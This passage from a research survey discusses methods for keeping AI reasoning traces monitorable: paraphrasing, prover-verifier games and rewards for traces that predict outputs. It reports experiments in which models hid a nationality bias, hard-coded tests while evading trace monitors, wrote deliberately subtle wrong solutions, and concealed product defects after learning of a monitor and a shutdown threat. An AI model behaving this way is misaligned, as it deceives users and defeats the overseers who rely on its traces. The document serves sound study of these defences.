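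In another experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a hidden reason influenced decisions through the ordinary meaning of the text. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted, and the researchers penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to write negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants, and reached about 90% accuracy. A model without this training could predict the decisions from the summaries just as well, so the summaries weren't using a private code. Neither model could recover the applicant's nationality from them. The researchers didn't test a paraphraser here, but a faithful one would have kept the negative summaries negative and left the reason for them just as hidden.

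*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' traces and found that it changed their outputs. This supports the assumption behind rewriting traces while a model is in use, which is that the model acts on the trace it is given. But when asked to explain the changed outputs, the models failed to acknowledge the most extreme insertions more than 90% of the time. A model's account of its behaviour can therefore omit a cause that was in its own trace. The result doesn't measure how often traces themselves leave out motives, because the models gave these explanations after the fact.

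A paraphrasing test can look reassuring because the trace leaves out the model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues expect a model with internalised reasoning to get a healthy paraphrasability score, because rewriting the filler in its trace doesn't affect the answer. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes writes empty or nearly empty traces, which give a paraphraser little or nothing to rewrite.

### What rewriting costs

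Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 prices and speeds, having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite GPT-4's text would add 5% to the price and 50% to the time a user waits. The percentage increase is larger for time because GPT-3.5-Turbo was much cheaper than GPT-4 but only twice as fast. A stronger paraphraser would increase both the price and the delay. A weak one may become unusable if the main model gets too far ahead for it to follow the reasoning.

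How much quality paraphrasing loses depends on the task. On maths questions, paraphrased GPT-4 answers kept nearly all of their advantage over GPT-3.5's, so the paraphraser preserved the stronger model's insights. On a broad set of everyday instructions, paraphrasing lowered performance by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt expected more trouble with code, where a paraphraser may need to know a whole codebase to tell which changes are harmless. They didn't test paraphrasing on code, although much of the evidence on reward hacking comes from coding.

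The most serious problem for monitoring is that paraphrasing can lose or alter evidence. In one original trace, Claude correctly calculated a value of −2, then wrote, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphraser changed "Actually, hang on" to "This is wrong", which claims an error where there was none. That does little harm in a maths trace, but a similar change could replace an expression of doubt about whether a shortcut is allowed with a decision to take it, or the reverse.

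Roger and Greenblatt made their paraphraser stricter by telling it to keep only what is relevant to answering the question. That instruction could make this problem worse, because the paraphraser may well drop a remark about fooling the tests. When traces are paraphrased during use, the developer can limit the damage by letting the monitor read the original trace as well. When a model is fine-tuned on paraphrased traces, it can learn to leave such remarks out, so these traces need the same check for missing admissions as restyled ones.

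## Legibility rewards from prover-verifier games

A legibility reward trains a model to write text that a weaker reader can follow and check, whereas a paraphraser rewrites text that the model has already written. But the model might learn just to please the reader, as it did in the Python experiment, where it learned to evade a fixed monitor. A prover-verifier game tries to prevent this by also training the reader, using texts written to fool it.

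Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers, not for clear reasoning. It became much better at the problems, but it started solving each one several ways in the same text. Late in training the text was largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

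Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate than with the original model's solutions, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

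### Completeness and soundness

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. In one example, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. A prover sends the verifier a pair of coordinates, and the verifier looks there. A location works well as a proof because it is easy to check and hard to fake. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and a trained verifier rejects it.

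Kirchner and colleagues adapted the idea to written solutions. Write x for a problem, h for a helpful prover and v(x, z) for the verifier's score for solution z, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). A solution is checkable if two properties hold:

Completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.

Soundness: for every x and every prover s in the same model family, if s(x) is wrong, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

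A verifier that accepts everything isn't sound, and one that rejects everything isn't complete. Neither property requires the verifier to accept every correct solution. It can reject a correct but muddled one, as long as it accepts the one the helpful prover gives. This freedom can push a prover towards clearer writing.

### A reward for convincing solutions

The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions, and in the sneaky role wrong ones. Let q be 1 if a solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the verifier's score. The theory needs a reward under which any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't, and under which a higher v earns more among those that fit. A simple reward that meets both conditions is

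r = q(1 + v).

In the helpful role, the reward for a correct solution is 1.4 if the verifier's score v is 0.4 and 1.9 if v is 0.9, so the model gets a higher reward by making the solution more convincing. The reward for a wrong solution is 0 regardless of its score. In the sneaky role, a wrong solution with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.9, and a correct one gets 0. Without the 1 in the formula, a correct solution with a score of 0 would get the same reward in the helpful role as a wrong one.

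The verifier minimises its errors on solutions from both of the prover's roles. It moves first by committing to a way of scoring, and the prover then chooses its best reply in each role. If neither side can do better under this order of play, they have reached a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to such an equilibrium. They assume that a prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, and that the verifier's loss is zero only when its scores match the truth. They also assume that every problem has a non-zero chance of coming up and has at least one correct and one wrong solution.

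One half of the proof starts with a verifier and a helpful prover that are complete and sound. With the reward r = q(1 + v), the helpful role earns the maximum of 2 on every problem. The verifier scores every wrong solution 0, so the sneaky role earns 1 for a wrong solution and would earn 0 for a correct one. The verifier makes no errors. No player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

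The other half of the proof starts with an equilibrium. The verifier could have had zero loss by scoring every solution truthfully, so its loss at the equilibrium must also be zero. If the helpful role gave a wrong solution to some problem, it would earn 0 there and could earn at least 1 by switching to a correct one. All its solutions must therefore be correct, and the verifier must score them 1 to keep its loss at zero, which proves completeness. If the verifier scored some wrong solution above 0, the sneaky role would submit that solution or one with a higher score, and the verifier's loss would no longer be zero. Every wrong solution must therefore score 0, which proves soundness.

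The last step depends on the verifier moving first. If it moved second, it would only have to score the submitted solutions correctly, and could still give high scores to wrong solutions that no prover had submitted yet.

Real training doesn't meet these assumptions. Language models choose their words partly at random and can't represent every possible mapping, and nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. The theory's results also depend on which strategies it allows. In the original yes-or-no game, the prover sends a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) proved in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that, without that game's original restrictions on strategies, a verifier-leading equilibrium can be neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They propose games with several rounds of questions and answers, which can in principle cover harder problems.

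Even a perfect equilibrium doesn't guarantee legible reasoning. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would be complete and sound while checking only the final answer, so the prover's reasoning could be nonsense. The game encourages legible reasoning only if the verifier is too weak to judge answers without it.

### How the rounds work

Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the prover was pretrained with about 1,000 times as much compute as the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained the prover on half of the combined set and the verifier on the other half.

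Each round begins by training the verifier, which receives pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score correct ones higher than wrong ones. The training objective converts the difference between two scores into a probability, so a lead of two points means about 88% confidence that the higher-scoring solution is the correct one. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover, and the wrong ones contain ordinary mistakes.

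The verifier's weights then stay fixed while reinforcement learning trains the prover. One model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, depending on its prompt. The sneaky prompt activates a "dishonest mode" and instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. In the main experiment, the round ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones.

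Both models then return to their starting weights. The only change is that the verifier's training data now includes solutions from both of the prover's roles in earlier rounds. Wrong solutions that fooled the verifier last time are now labelled as wrong in that data, so the prover has to find another way to fool it.

In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the sneaky solution from round 1, the prover follows the right steps but calculates five times nine as 36. In the one from round 3, the prover uses the father's multiplier for Shawna, which makes her 15 and her father 75. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would catch the first error but miss the second.

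The reward that worked best in practice doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Kirchner and colleagues compared each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role, then assigned rewards according to this table.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 above average | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 above average | −0.5 | +0.5 |
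| Correct | Below average | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Below average | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average earns more than a correct one that scores below average. The researchers chose this to put convincingness ahead of correctness. They also tried a reward much closer to q(1 + v), which gave the verifier's score to solutions that fit the role and a constant penalty to the rest. Under that reward, the two roles developed styles so different that even a very small classifier could tell them apart. A verifier can then recognise the sneaky role by its style and learn little about checking maths. With the reward in the table, the roles were hard to tell apart by the last round.

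Training with the second reward went so poorly that the researchers didn't test the resulting solutions on people. The theorem and the favourable human results therefore apply to different rewards.

### What the verifiers and the human readers learned to catch

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful role, using three rewards. These attackers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4 when the verifier had only a thousandth of the prover's compute.

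In another test, the verifier had to choose the best solution from a set in which half were correct. Later verifiers gave the top score to a correct solution more often than earlier ones did, even in large sets, which are more likely to contain an unusually persuasive wrong solution.

The results depended heavily on the gap in size between the prover and the verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the prover filled its solutions with phrases about introducing useful concepts. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. A verifier that can solve the problems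 itself also has less need to read the reasoning. Either way, a developer would have to find a suitable gap again for each new model and kind of task.

In the main human study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments, again with 45 seconds for each. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful role's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end they judged these about as well as the original model's solutions, although the trained model solved many more problems. The game thus preserved legibility, which correctness-only training had destroyed, but didn't improve it.

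The evidence for the sneaky role is weaker. People judged its solutions less accurately in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have made them more accurate, but fatigue could explain the decline. A separate check with GPT-4 supports the idea that the flaws became subtler. When it scored small portions of the wrong solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds while the worst portion stayed very poor, which means the errors had become confined to fewer places.

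If both human results hold up, a small model is a reasonable stand-in for a hurried person, at least on school maths. They would also mean that training the prover to fool a small model made it better at fooling people.

### The legibility tax

The model in its helpful role solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as correctness-only training did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% with the game and about 80% with correctness-only training.

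Making solutions legible may reduce accuracy less than the experiment suggests. The prover had to find the answer and persuade the verifier in the same text, and these aims can conflict. For example, trying a second method may help a model get the answer right but make the solution harder to check. The developers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

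Kim and Lee separate correctness from legibility. They first train a solver only to be correct, then freeze its weights. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role it must keep the solver's final answer, and in the sneaky role it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Because the solver may be wrong on some problems, completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the faithful translation when the solver's answer is correct. They prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases in which the faithful translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound.

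They used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier. On 1,024 school maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. Their version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model.

The comparison with the ordinary game overstates the benefit of decoupling. In the ordinary game, the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could have been another main cause of the gap. Training in the ordinary game also stopped at round 4, while the decoupled game ran for eight. The near-perfect match between solver and translator isn't surprising, because the faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it.

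Kim and Lee did no human test, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier for people to check. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples lost a necessary step. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lends over two days, if it lends 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. The solver calculates 126 for the second day, adds 42 and answers 168. By round 8, the faithful translation calculates 126, leaves out the addition and gives 168. The sneaky translation contains the same steps but gives 126, so the correct solution no longer shows the step that distinguishes it from the wrong one. The verifier may be able to do the addition itself, but rewarding translations for convincing it evidently doesn't ensure that they include every necessary step.

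The translator also has an incentive to defend the solver's mistakes. In the theoretical game, the faithful role earns more for a more convincing translation even when the solver's answer is wrong. Kim and Lee tried to correct this in their training reward by making a high score count against the translation when the solver is wrong. But a translation that scores below average gets a flat penalty of −2, while the penalty for a high score can't exceed about 1.7, the highest standardised score possible in the groups of four translations they compare. A convincing defence of a mistake is therefore always penalised less than an unconvincing one.

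### Whether the game resists obfuscation

The strongest reason to expect some resistance is that, unlike the fixed monitor in the Python experiment, each new verifier trains on the earlier successful deceptions, labeled as wrong. The labels come from known answers rather than the verifier's own judgments, so a persuasive prover can't gradually change what counts as correct.

This protection covers only the attacks that training finds. Kirchner and colleagues describe their tests as far from complete, and an attacker that fails in 8,000 steps might succeed with more training or another method. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that a verifier's worst-case error matters more for safety than its average error. A verifier can be right on nearly all solutions and still be easy to fool with a particular kind.

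Retraining may also work less well when the verifier receives arguments from only one side. In a question-answering study by Arnesen and colleagues, cited by Hammond and Adam-Day, training the models that argue made the verifier more accurate when two models debated, but not when a single adviser argued alone. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier is given one solution at a time, which they consider closer to the single-adviser setup.

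A more basic limitation for monitoring is that the labels cover whether a solution is correct, not the prover's motive. Suppose the prover writes programs and visible tests determine which are correct. A program that hard-codes the expected results passes the tests, so the verifier learns to treat it as correct. This training doesn't teach the verifier to penalize an explanation that admits the hard-coding, but it doesn't teach it to prefer one either. An explanation that presents the special case as ordinary good practice could receive just as high a reward.

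Better tests would label the hard-coded program as wrong, and under r = q(1 + v) it would get zero reward in the helpful role. The reward the researchers used is less strict. A wrong solution that scores 0.2 above average gets −0.2, while one below average gets −1. A model that can't solve a problem honestly therefore does better if its failed attempt sounds slightly more plausible than usual.

Some misbehaviour doesn't produce a wrong answer. A model might recommend a supplier because earlier training made it favour that company, and the supplier might still meet every stated requirement. The model's written case could then be accurate and easy to check without mentioning the real reason. A developer could train the verifier to detect misbehaviour instead of errors, but would first need reliable labels for misbehaviour. Rewarding a trace for making a monitor accurate is also a form of direct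 grading.

The sneaky role creates a separate risk because the game trains the same weights to write honest solutions under one prompt and deceptive ones under another. Kirchner and colleagues think shared weights may explain why the helpful role's accuracy fell near the end of each round, so training one role may affect the other. They also think the sneaky prover could be useful for training models that find errors. A developer who wanted only the helpful role could train the two as separate models and delete the sneaky one, but this would take more computation.

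### Would legible traces help a weak monitor?

The models in these experiments wrote solutions for someone to read. The prompt asked them to explain every step to a student, and there was no separate reasoning trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studied how legible real reasoning traces are to weaker models, but did not train any models to be more legible.

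They cut off correct traces at various points, gave the opening part to a small model and asked it to finish the problem. A trace scores higher the more often the small model reaches the right answer, averaged over all the cut-off points. They scored about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, had the second-lowest score. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the next most accurate, ranked first and third, so an accurate model can still produce traces that weaker models can use. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and the score was only mildly negative (−0.39). Longer traces tended to score higher, so rewarding this kind of legibility could work against a length penalty.

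Roytburg and colleagues then asked small monitors to judge whether traces had reached the right answer. They planted errors in some of the traces and measured precision for each model, meaning the share of flagged traces that were wrong. On the maths problems, precision was higher for models whose traces scored well, with a correlation of 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. On the science questions, the correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.09 after the same adjustment. Their explanation is that a small monitor can check a calculation step by step but can't supply scientific facts it doesn't know.

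These are correlations across a dozen models, and the researchers don't claim that making a trace more legible would make a monitor more accurate. Their monitors also looked for wrong answers, so the results don't show whether legible traces reveal cheating. The results suggest that a legibility reward would help weak monitors most where the evidence is in the trace itself, as in maths, and much less where judging the trace requires outside knowledge.

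### Which text should get the reward

If a developer applied the game to a private trace, where a model tries and abandons ideas, the verifier would be grading the text that monitors rely on. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* counts confused reasoning as legible if a person can still follow it, but a verifier trained to predict correctness may learn to score such reasoning lower, because visible confusion often comes before a wrong answer. The model could then raise its score by leaving out its doubts and false starts, including a passing worry that a shortcut might be cheating.

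Kirchner and colleagues warn against training the trace in this way, saying that any optimization pressure on it may limit performance and make a model more likely to hide its intent. The sneaky role would increase that second risk, since it would reward the model for writing misleading private reasoning.

Rewarding only the final answer avoids grading the trace directly, but it may still change the trace, as penalties on outputs did. This effect is hard to predict. A model that learns to explain each step to users might also write fuller traces, or it might start tidying its traces along with its answers. If the trace stays candid, the user gets an answer that is easy to check, and the monitor can still read the rough working. The monitor can also compare the two, and an answer that rests on an argument missing from the trace would deserve a closer look.

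A separate translator protects the trace better than the "mind and face" design, which leaves conditional spillover possible. The solver's weights are fixed before the translator's training starts, so the legibility reward can't affect the trace. A translation would also give customers something presentable to read, which would remove one commercial reason for cleaning up the trace.

But the translation can't replace the trace as evidence. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, even if the reasoning differs. If a solver's trace shows that it took the answer from a leaked file, the translator can leave that out, write a sound derivation of the same answer and get a full score. A monitor should therefore read the solver's original trace. The developer should also keep the translations out of the solver's later training data, since fine-tuning on them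 could teach it post-hoc reasoning.

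## Rewarding traces that predict the output

A trace can be easy to follow and still have little to do with the output. In the same February 2026 paper as their Python experiment, Anwar and colleagues proposed rewarding a trace more the better it predicts the output. This method doesn't need a monitor to read the trace or anyone to label behaviour as good or bad.

Rewarding traces that predict the output puts optimization pressure directly on the trace, which OpenAI tries to avoid. But unlike a penalty for suspicious remarks, this reward doesn't encourage the model to hide cheating, because a trace that mentions the cheating predicts it very well.

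### How to score a prediction

Write x for the prompt, z for the trace, o for the output and π for the model's probabilities. The researchers want to increase the conditional mutual information between output and trace,

I(O; Z | X) = average of ln[π(o | x, z) / π(o | x)].

Here π(o | x, z) is the probability of the output after one particular trace, and π(o | x) is its average probability over all the traces the model might write for that prompt. Suppose a prompt leads to two equally likely outputs. If the trace always determines the output, the information is ln 2 nats (about 0.69), or one bit. The information is zero if both outputs remain equally likely after every trace. It is also zero if the model always gives the same output, because the prompt already determines it.

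Averaging over every possible trace is impractical, so the researchers use the group of attempts that reinforcement learning samples anyway. The score for attempt i in a group of n is

Î_i = ln π(o_i | x, z_i) − ln[(1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k)].

This reward compares an output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces in the group. It requires no extra attempts, but the model has to compute the probability of every output after every trace, or 256 calculations for a group of 16.

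Suppose a programming task has only two possible outputs, an honest program and a hard-coded one. The model writes the honest program with probability 0.9 if its trace contains a plan for a general solution, 0.1 if the trace contains a plan to hard-code, and 0.5 if the trace is vague. The model makes four attempts.

| Trace | Output | Probability after own trace | Average over the four traces | Score |
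|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a general solution | Honest | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.41 |
| Announces hard-coding | Hard-coded | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.81 |
| Vague | Hard-coded | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.22 |
| Plans a general solution | Hard-coded | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 |

The misleading trace gets by far the lowest score. The trace that openly announces hard-coding gets the highest, above the honest attempt, because hard-coding was less likely after the other traces. So the reward does not favor honest programs. If all four traces announced hard-coding and all four programs were hard-coded, every score would be zero.

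In training, the researchers divide the score by the output's length so that the model doesn't gain by writing longer outputs. The reward is then min(aÎ, b), where a sets its strength and b caps it.

### What the theory proves

Suppose a monitor has to predict some property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains from reading the trace as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

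0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

so a trace can't help unless it carries information about Y. They also split the information about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The term I(Y; Z | X) measures what the trace reveals about the property, and the other term measures whatever else it reveals about the output. If the total is zero, both terms are zero, so a trace can help a monitor only if it is informative about the output. But an informative trace may still not help, because all of its information may concern something other than the property. For example, a trace that specifies only the names of a program's variables makes the program easier to predict but doesn't help a monitor detect a cheat.

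The information a trace must supply rises steeply with the accuracy a developer wants. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, a monitor needs at least 0.12 bits from the trace to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

If training only adds to a trace, and the additions make the trace more informative about the output, an ideal monitor can't get worse at predicting any property of the output and gets better at predicting at least one. But that property may not be one the developer cares about, and real training can also remove content from the trace.

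Real monitors also fall short of the ideal in two ways. The information gap is a monitor's error in predicting which output will follow a trace, for example because it can't decode a private code. Elicitation error is the error it would make in judging the property even when given the output, perhaps because it misses a subtle cheat or its instructions define cheating vaguely. If the information gap is G and the elicitation error is E, both measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2(G + E)) below the ideal monitor's.

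Using the model as its own monitor would remove the information gap, since the model can interpret its own encoded reasoning, but the elicitation error would remain. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models are poor at encoding their reasoning. Their reward changes only what the model writes, so it can't help a monitor that fails to recognize cheating.

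### Adding the reward to training against a monitor

The researchers tested the reward on three tasks, each with a loophole and a separate check for cheating. The first was the Python task with its hidden test. In the second, BigMath, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on hard maths problems, and the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The prompt included a hint that negative answers would earn more reward. In the third, a coding version of the same model translated mathematical statements into Lean 4, a formal language that a computer can check. The model earned the task reward if the translation compiled, so it could cheat by writing a trivially true statement. A judge model checked whether the translation kept the original meaning.

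The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps. The monitor reward is given for traces in which the monitor detects no cheating. "Correct reward" means training on the separate check, with no loophole and no monitor.

| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| | Task and monitor | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| | Task, monitor and information | 89% | 12% | 71% |
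| | Correct reward | 92% | 7% | 78% |
| BigMath | Task only | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| | Task and monitor | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| | Task, monitor and information | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| | Correct reward | 90% | 3% | 24% |
| Lean 4 | Task only | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| | Task and monitor | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| | Task, monitor and information | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| | Correct reward | 79% | 7% | 34% |

On BigMath and Lean 4, traces stopped revealing the cheating even when the model was trained with the task reward alone. Nearly all the outputs were cheats, so the monitor's accuracies of 32% and 16% mean that it missed most of them, although the model had not been rewarded for evading it. Adding the monitor reward made this worse on all three tasks.

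One BigMath problem asks how much of a small snowball is left when a larger one has half melted. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, a model trained with the task and monitor rewards reached one half in its reasoning, then answered −50. The monitor, which saw only the reasoning, judged the attempt genuine. A model trained with the information reward also reached one half in its reasoning, and gave that as its answer. The correct answer is one fifth, so both models were wrong, but the second model's answer followed from its reasoning.

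The large drop in cheating is the clearest benefit of the information reward. The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on how often the model cheats. On the Python task, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right about 88% of the time, almost the same as the 89% in the table. On BigMath, it would have been more accurate than the real monitor, at about 99% compared with 94%. These figures therefore don't show that the traces revealed the remaining cheating.

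The Lean 4 result is the weakest of the three. The model still cheated in a quarter of its attempts, and the monitor was right only 51% of the time, while one that never raised an alarm would have been right 74% of the time. Under every reward, the information score was only weakly related to the monitor's accuracy on this task. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gave a similar result. Its cheating rate fell to 18%, from 83% under the task reward alone, and the monitor's accuracy was again 51%.

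The reward also needed careful tuning. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Python task, setting the cap b too low left much of the cheating in place, while setting it too high led the model to write degenerate text that earned the information reward but often contained no working program. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had information scores almost a hundred times smaller, so it needed a much larger value of a. The researchers could tell which settings worked because they had hidden tests. A developer who doesn't know where the loopholes are would have to tune the reward without such tests.

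### A separate stage of training

In their October 2026 follow-up, Anwar and colleagues tested whether the information reward could repair traces that had already become less informative. They dropped the task and monitor rewards and used the information reward in a separate stage after ordinary training. They made three changes to the method.

The follow-up concentrates on the least informative traces by capping scores at the 75th percentile within each group. In the invented example, the cap would lower the top score from 0.81 to about 0.51. The model then gains little by making its best traces even more predictive. Without the cap, monitorability scores were lower in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes only barely.

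They also limit how far training can change what a trace means. For a given prompt and trace, they compare the probabilities of outputs with those of the reference model, the model as it was before this stage:

χ² = Σ_o [π(o | x, z)² / π_ref(o | x, z)] − 1.

Suppose the plan for a general solution originally led to an honest program 90% of the time and a hard-coded one 10% of the time. If the same plan now leads to an honest program 80% of the time, χ² is 0.11. If it leads to each kind of program 50% of the time, χ² is 1.78. The researchers set a limit on the divergence, such as 0.4, and training increases the weight of a penalty whenever the measured divergence exceeds that limit.

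Without such a limit, a model could raise its score by turning a harmless phrase into a private signal for hard-coding. A limit on the overall mix of outputs wouldn't prevent this, because changes in the meaning of different traces could cancel out. The χ² limit penalizes changes in meaning but lets the model write different traces.

Finally, the researchers separate the gradients so that the information reward applies only to the words of the trace and the χ² penalty applies only to the words of the output. Training the trace can still change the outputs, because the same parameters produce both (parametric spillover), but the penalty counteracts this.

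To test the method, they trained three models on the Python task with the task and monitor rewards and chose the one that cheated most. They then applied the method to that model and tested it on 192 unseen problems, with four attempts at each. The table shows averages over five runs with a χ² budget of 0.4 and over three runs with no limit.

| Model | Cheating | Honest success | Cheats flagged | False alarms |
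|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, with the χ² limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The runs without the limit produced less cheating, but much of the cheating had been replaced by programs that didn't work. About 69% of their programs failed even the visible tests, compared with 25% with the limit. The monitor caught more of the remaining cheating, but it also raised five times as many false alarms. Although g-mean², calculated from these averages, was higher without the limit (0.44 against 0.36), the three runs without it differed widely.

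With the limit, the monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheats, or about 17% of all programs. That is a big improvement on 85%, but a developer couldn't rely on the monitor alone. The reward needs no labels, but the researchers chose the budget of 0.4 by comparing how often the monitor was right during training, which required knowing which programs were cheats.

### Revealing a behaviour or replacing it

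The link between trace and output can improve in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model keeps cheating but now says so in its trace. In replacement, it changes both its trace and its behaviour, which in the Python task means reasoning about the problem and writing an honest program. The reward favours neither, so the outcome depends on which behaviours the model is already capable of and how easily training can elicit them. A model that has almost never described a cheat openly is unlikely to start, while one that can still solve the problems honestly can easily do that instead.

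To find out which had happened, the researchers had one model write programs after traces from the other. The original model wrote honest solutions 12.0% of the time after its own traces and 47.6% of the time after the retrained model's traces. The retrained model wrote them 48.2% of the time after its own traces. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the new traces, and retraining had hardly changed how the model responded to them, which points to replacement.

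The χ² limit's role in this is less clear. In the runs without it, swapping one model for the other after the same trace changed the success rate by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.3. The difference between runs with and without the limit came mainly from the traces they produced, and the test can't show whether the limit prevented a change of meaning.

Some of the cheating must also have become easier to see. Flagged cheats rose from 1.2% of all programs to 9.6%, while false alarms barely increased. If training had only removed hidden cheats, flagged cheats would have become a larger share of the cheating but no more common overall.

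Another experiment, following a design by Haskins and colleagues (2026), used a fictional company's customer-support model. Fine-tuning on invented documents taught GPT-OSS-120B to deny known product defects. More documents then described a monitor that reads traces and a threat to shut down models that reveal their concealment. The model kept denying defects but reasoned about them less openly, for instance by arguing that the answer should be "no" because no public notice existed. No reward had been applied to its traces, and the documents contained no examples of veiled reasoning.

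After the new training, the model denied the defect in 25% of the relevant cases, down from 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials, up from 40%. Detection rose by almost the same amount in scenarios that produced denials both before and after, so the increase wasn't just due to hidden denials disappearing. The denial rate varied a lot between runs. Without the χ² limit, the model stopped denying the defect altogether.

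Replacement was welcome in both experiments, but it is a change in behaviour and doesn't show that a monitor would catch the next problem. Training could also make a model cheat more if the easiest thing for it to learn is to cheat openly and describe the cheating in its trace, since such attempts also score well.

A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which nobody had deliberately degraded, provides better evidence about monitoring. The researchers trained it on three collections of harmful requests. Two monitors read the request and part of the trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. On one collection, SORRY-Bench, balanced accuracy rose by about five points for both monitors even though the share of unsafe responses hardly changed (21.9%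 before training, 22.8% after), so replacement is a less likely explanation there.

### Repairing compressed traces

The follow-up also used the information reward to try to restore the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B's traces had lost under the length penalty. On GPQA-Diamond, after 200 steps of compression, the reward with a χ² budget of 1 raised the monitorability score to 3.657, recovering 56.3% of the loss. The median trace had shrunk from 881 tokens to 261 and grew back to 384, which preserved 80.2% of the reduction in length. On MMLU-Pro, the reward recovered 42.4% of the loss and preserved 82.2% of the reduction, and on AIME it recovered 23.6% and preserved 72.5%.

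The repair may be less valuable than it looks from these figures, because a developer could also get longer and more complete traces by compressing less. A copy of the model saved after 100 steps of compression produced traces about as long as the repaired model's.

| Test | Model | Median tokens | Monitorability score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 100 steps of compression | 367 | 3.617 | 46.5% |
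| | 200 steps, then repair | 384 | 3.657 | 46.6% |
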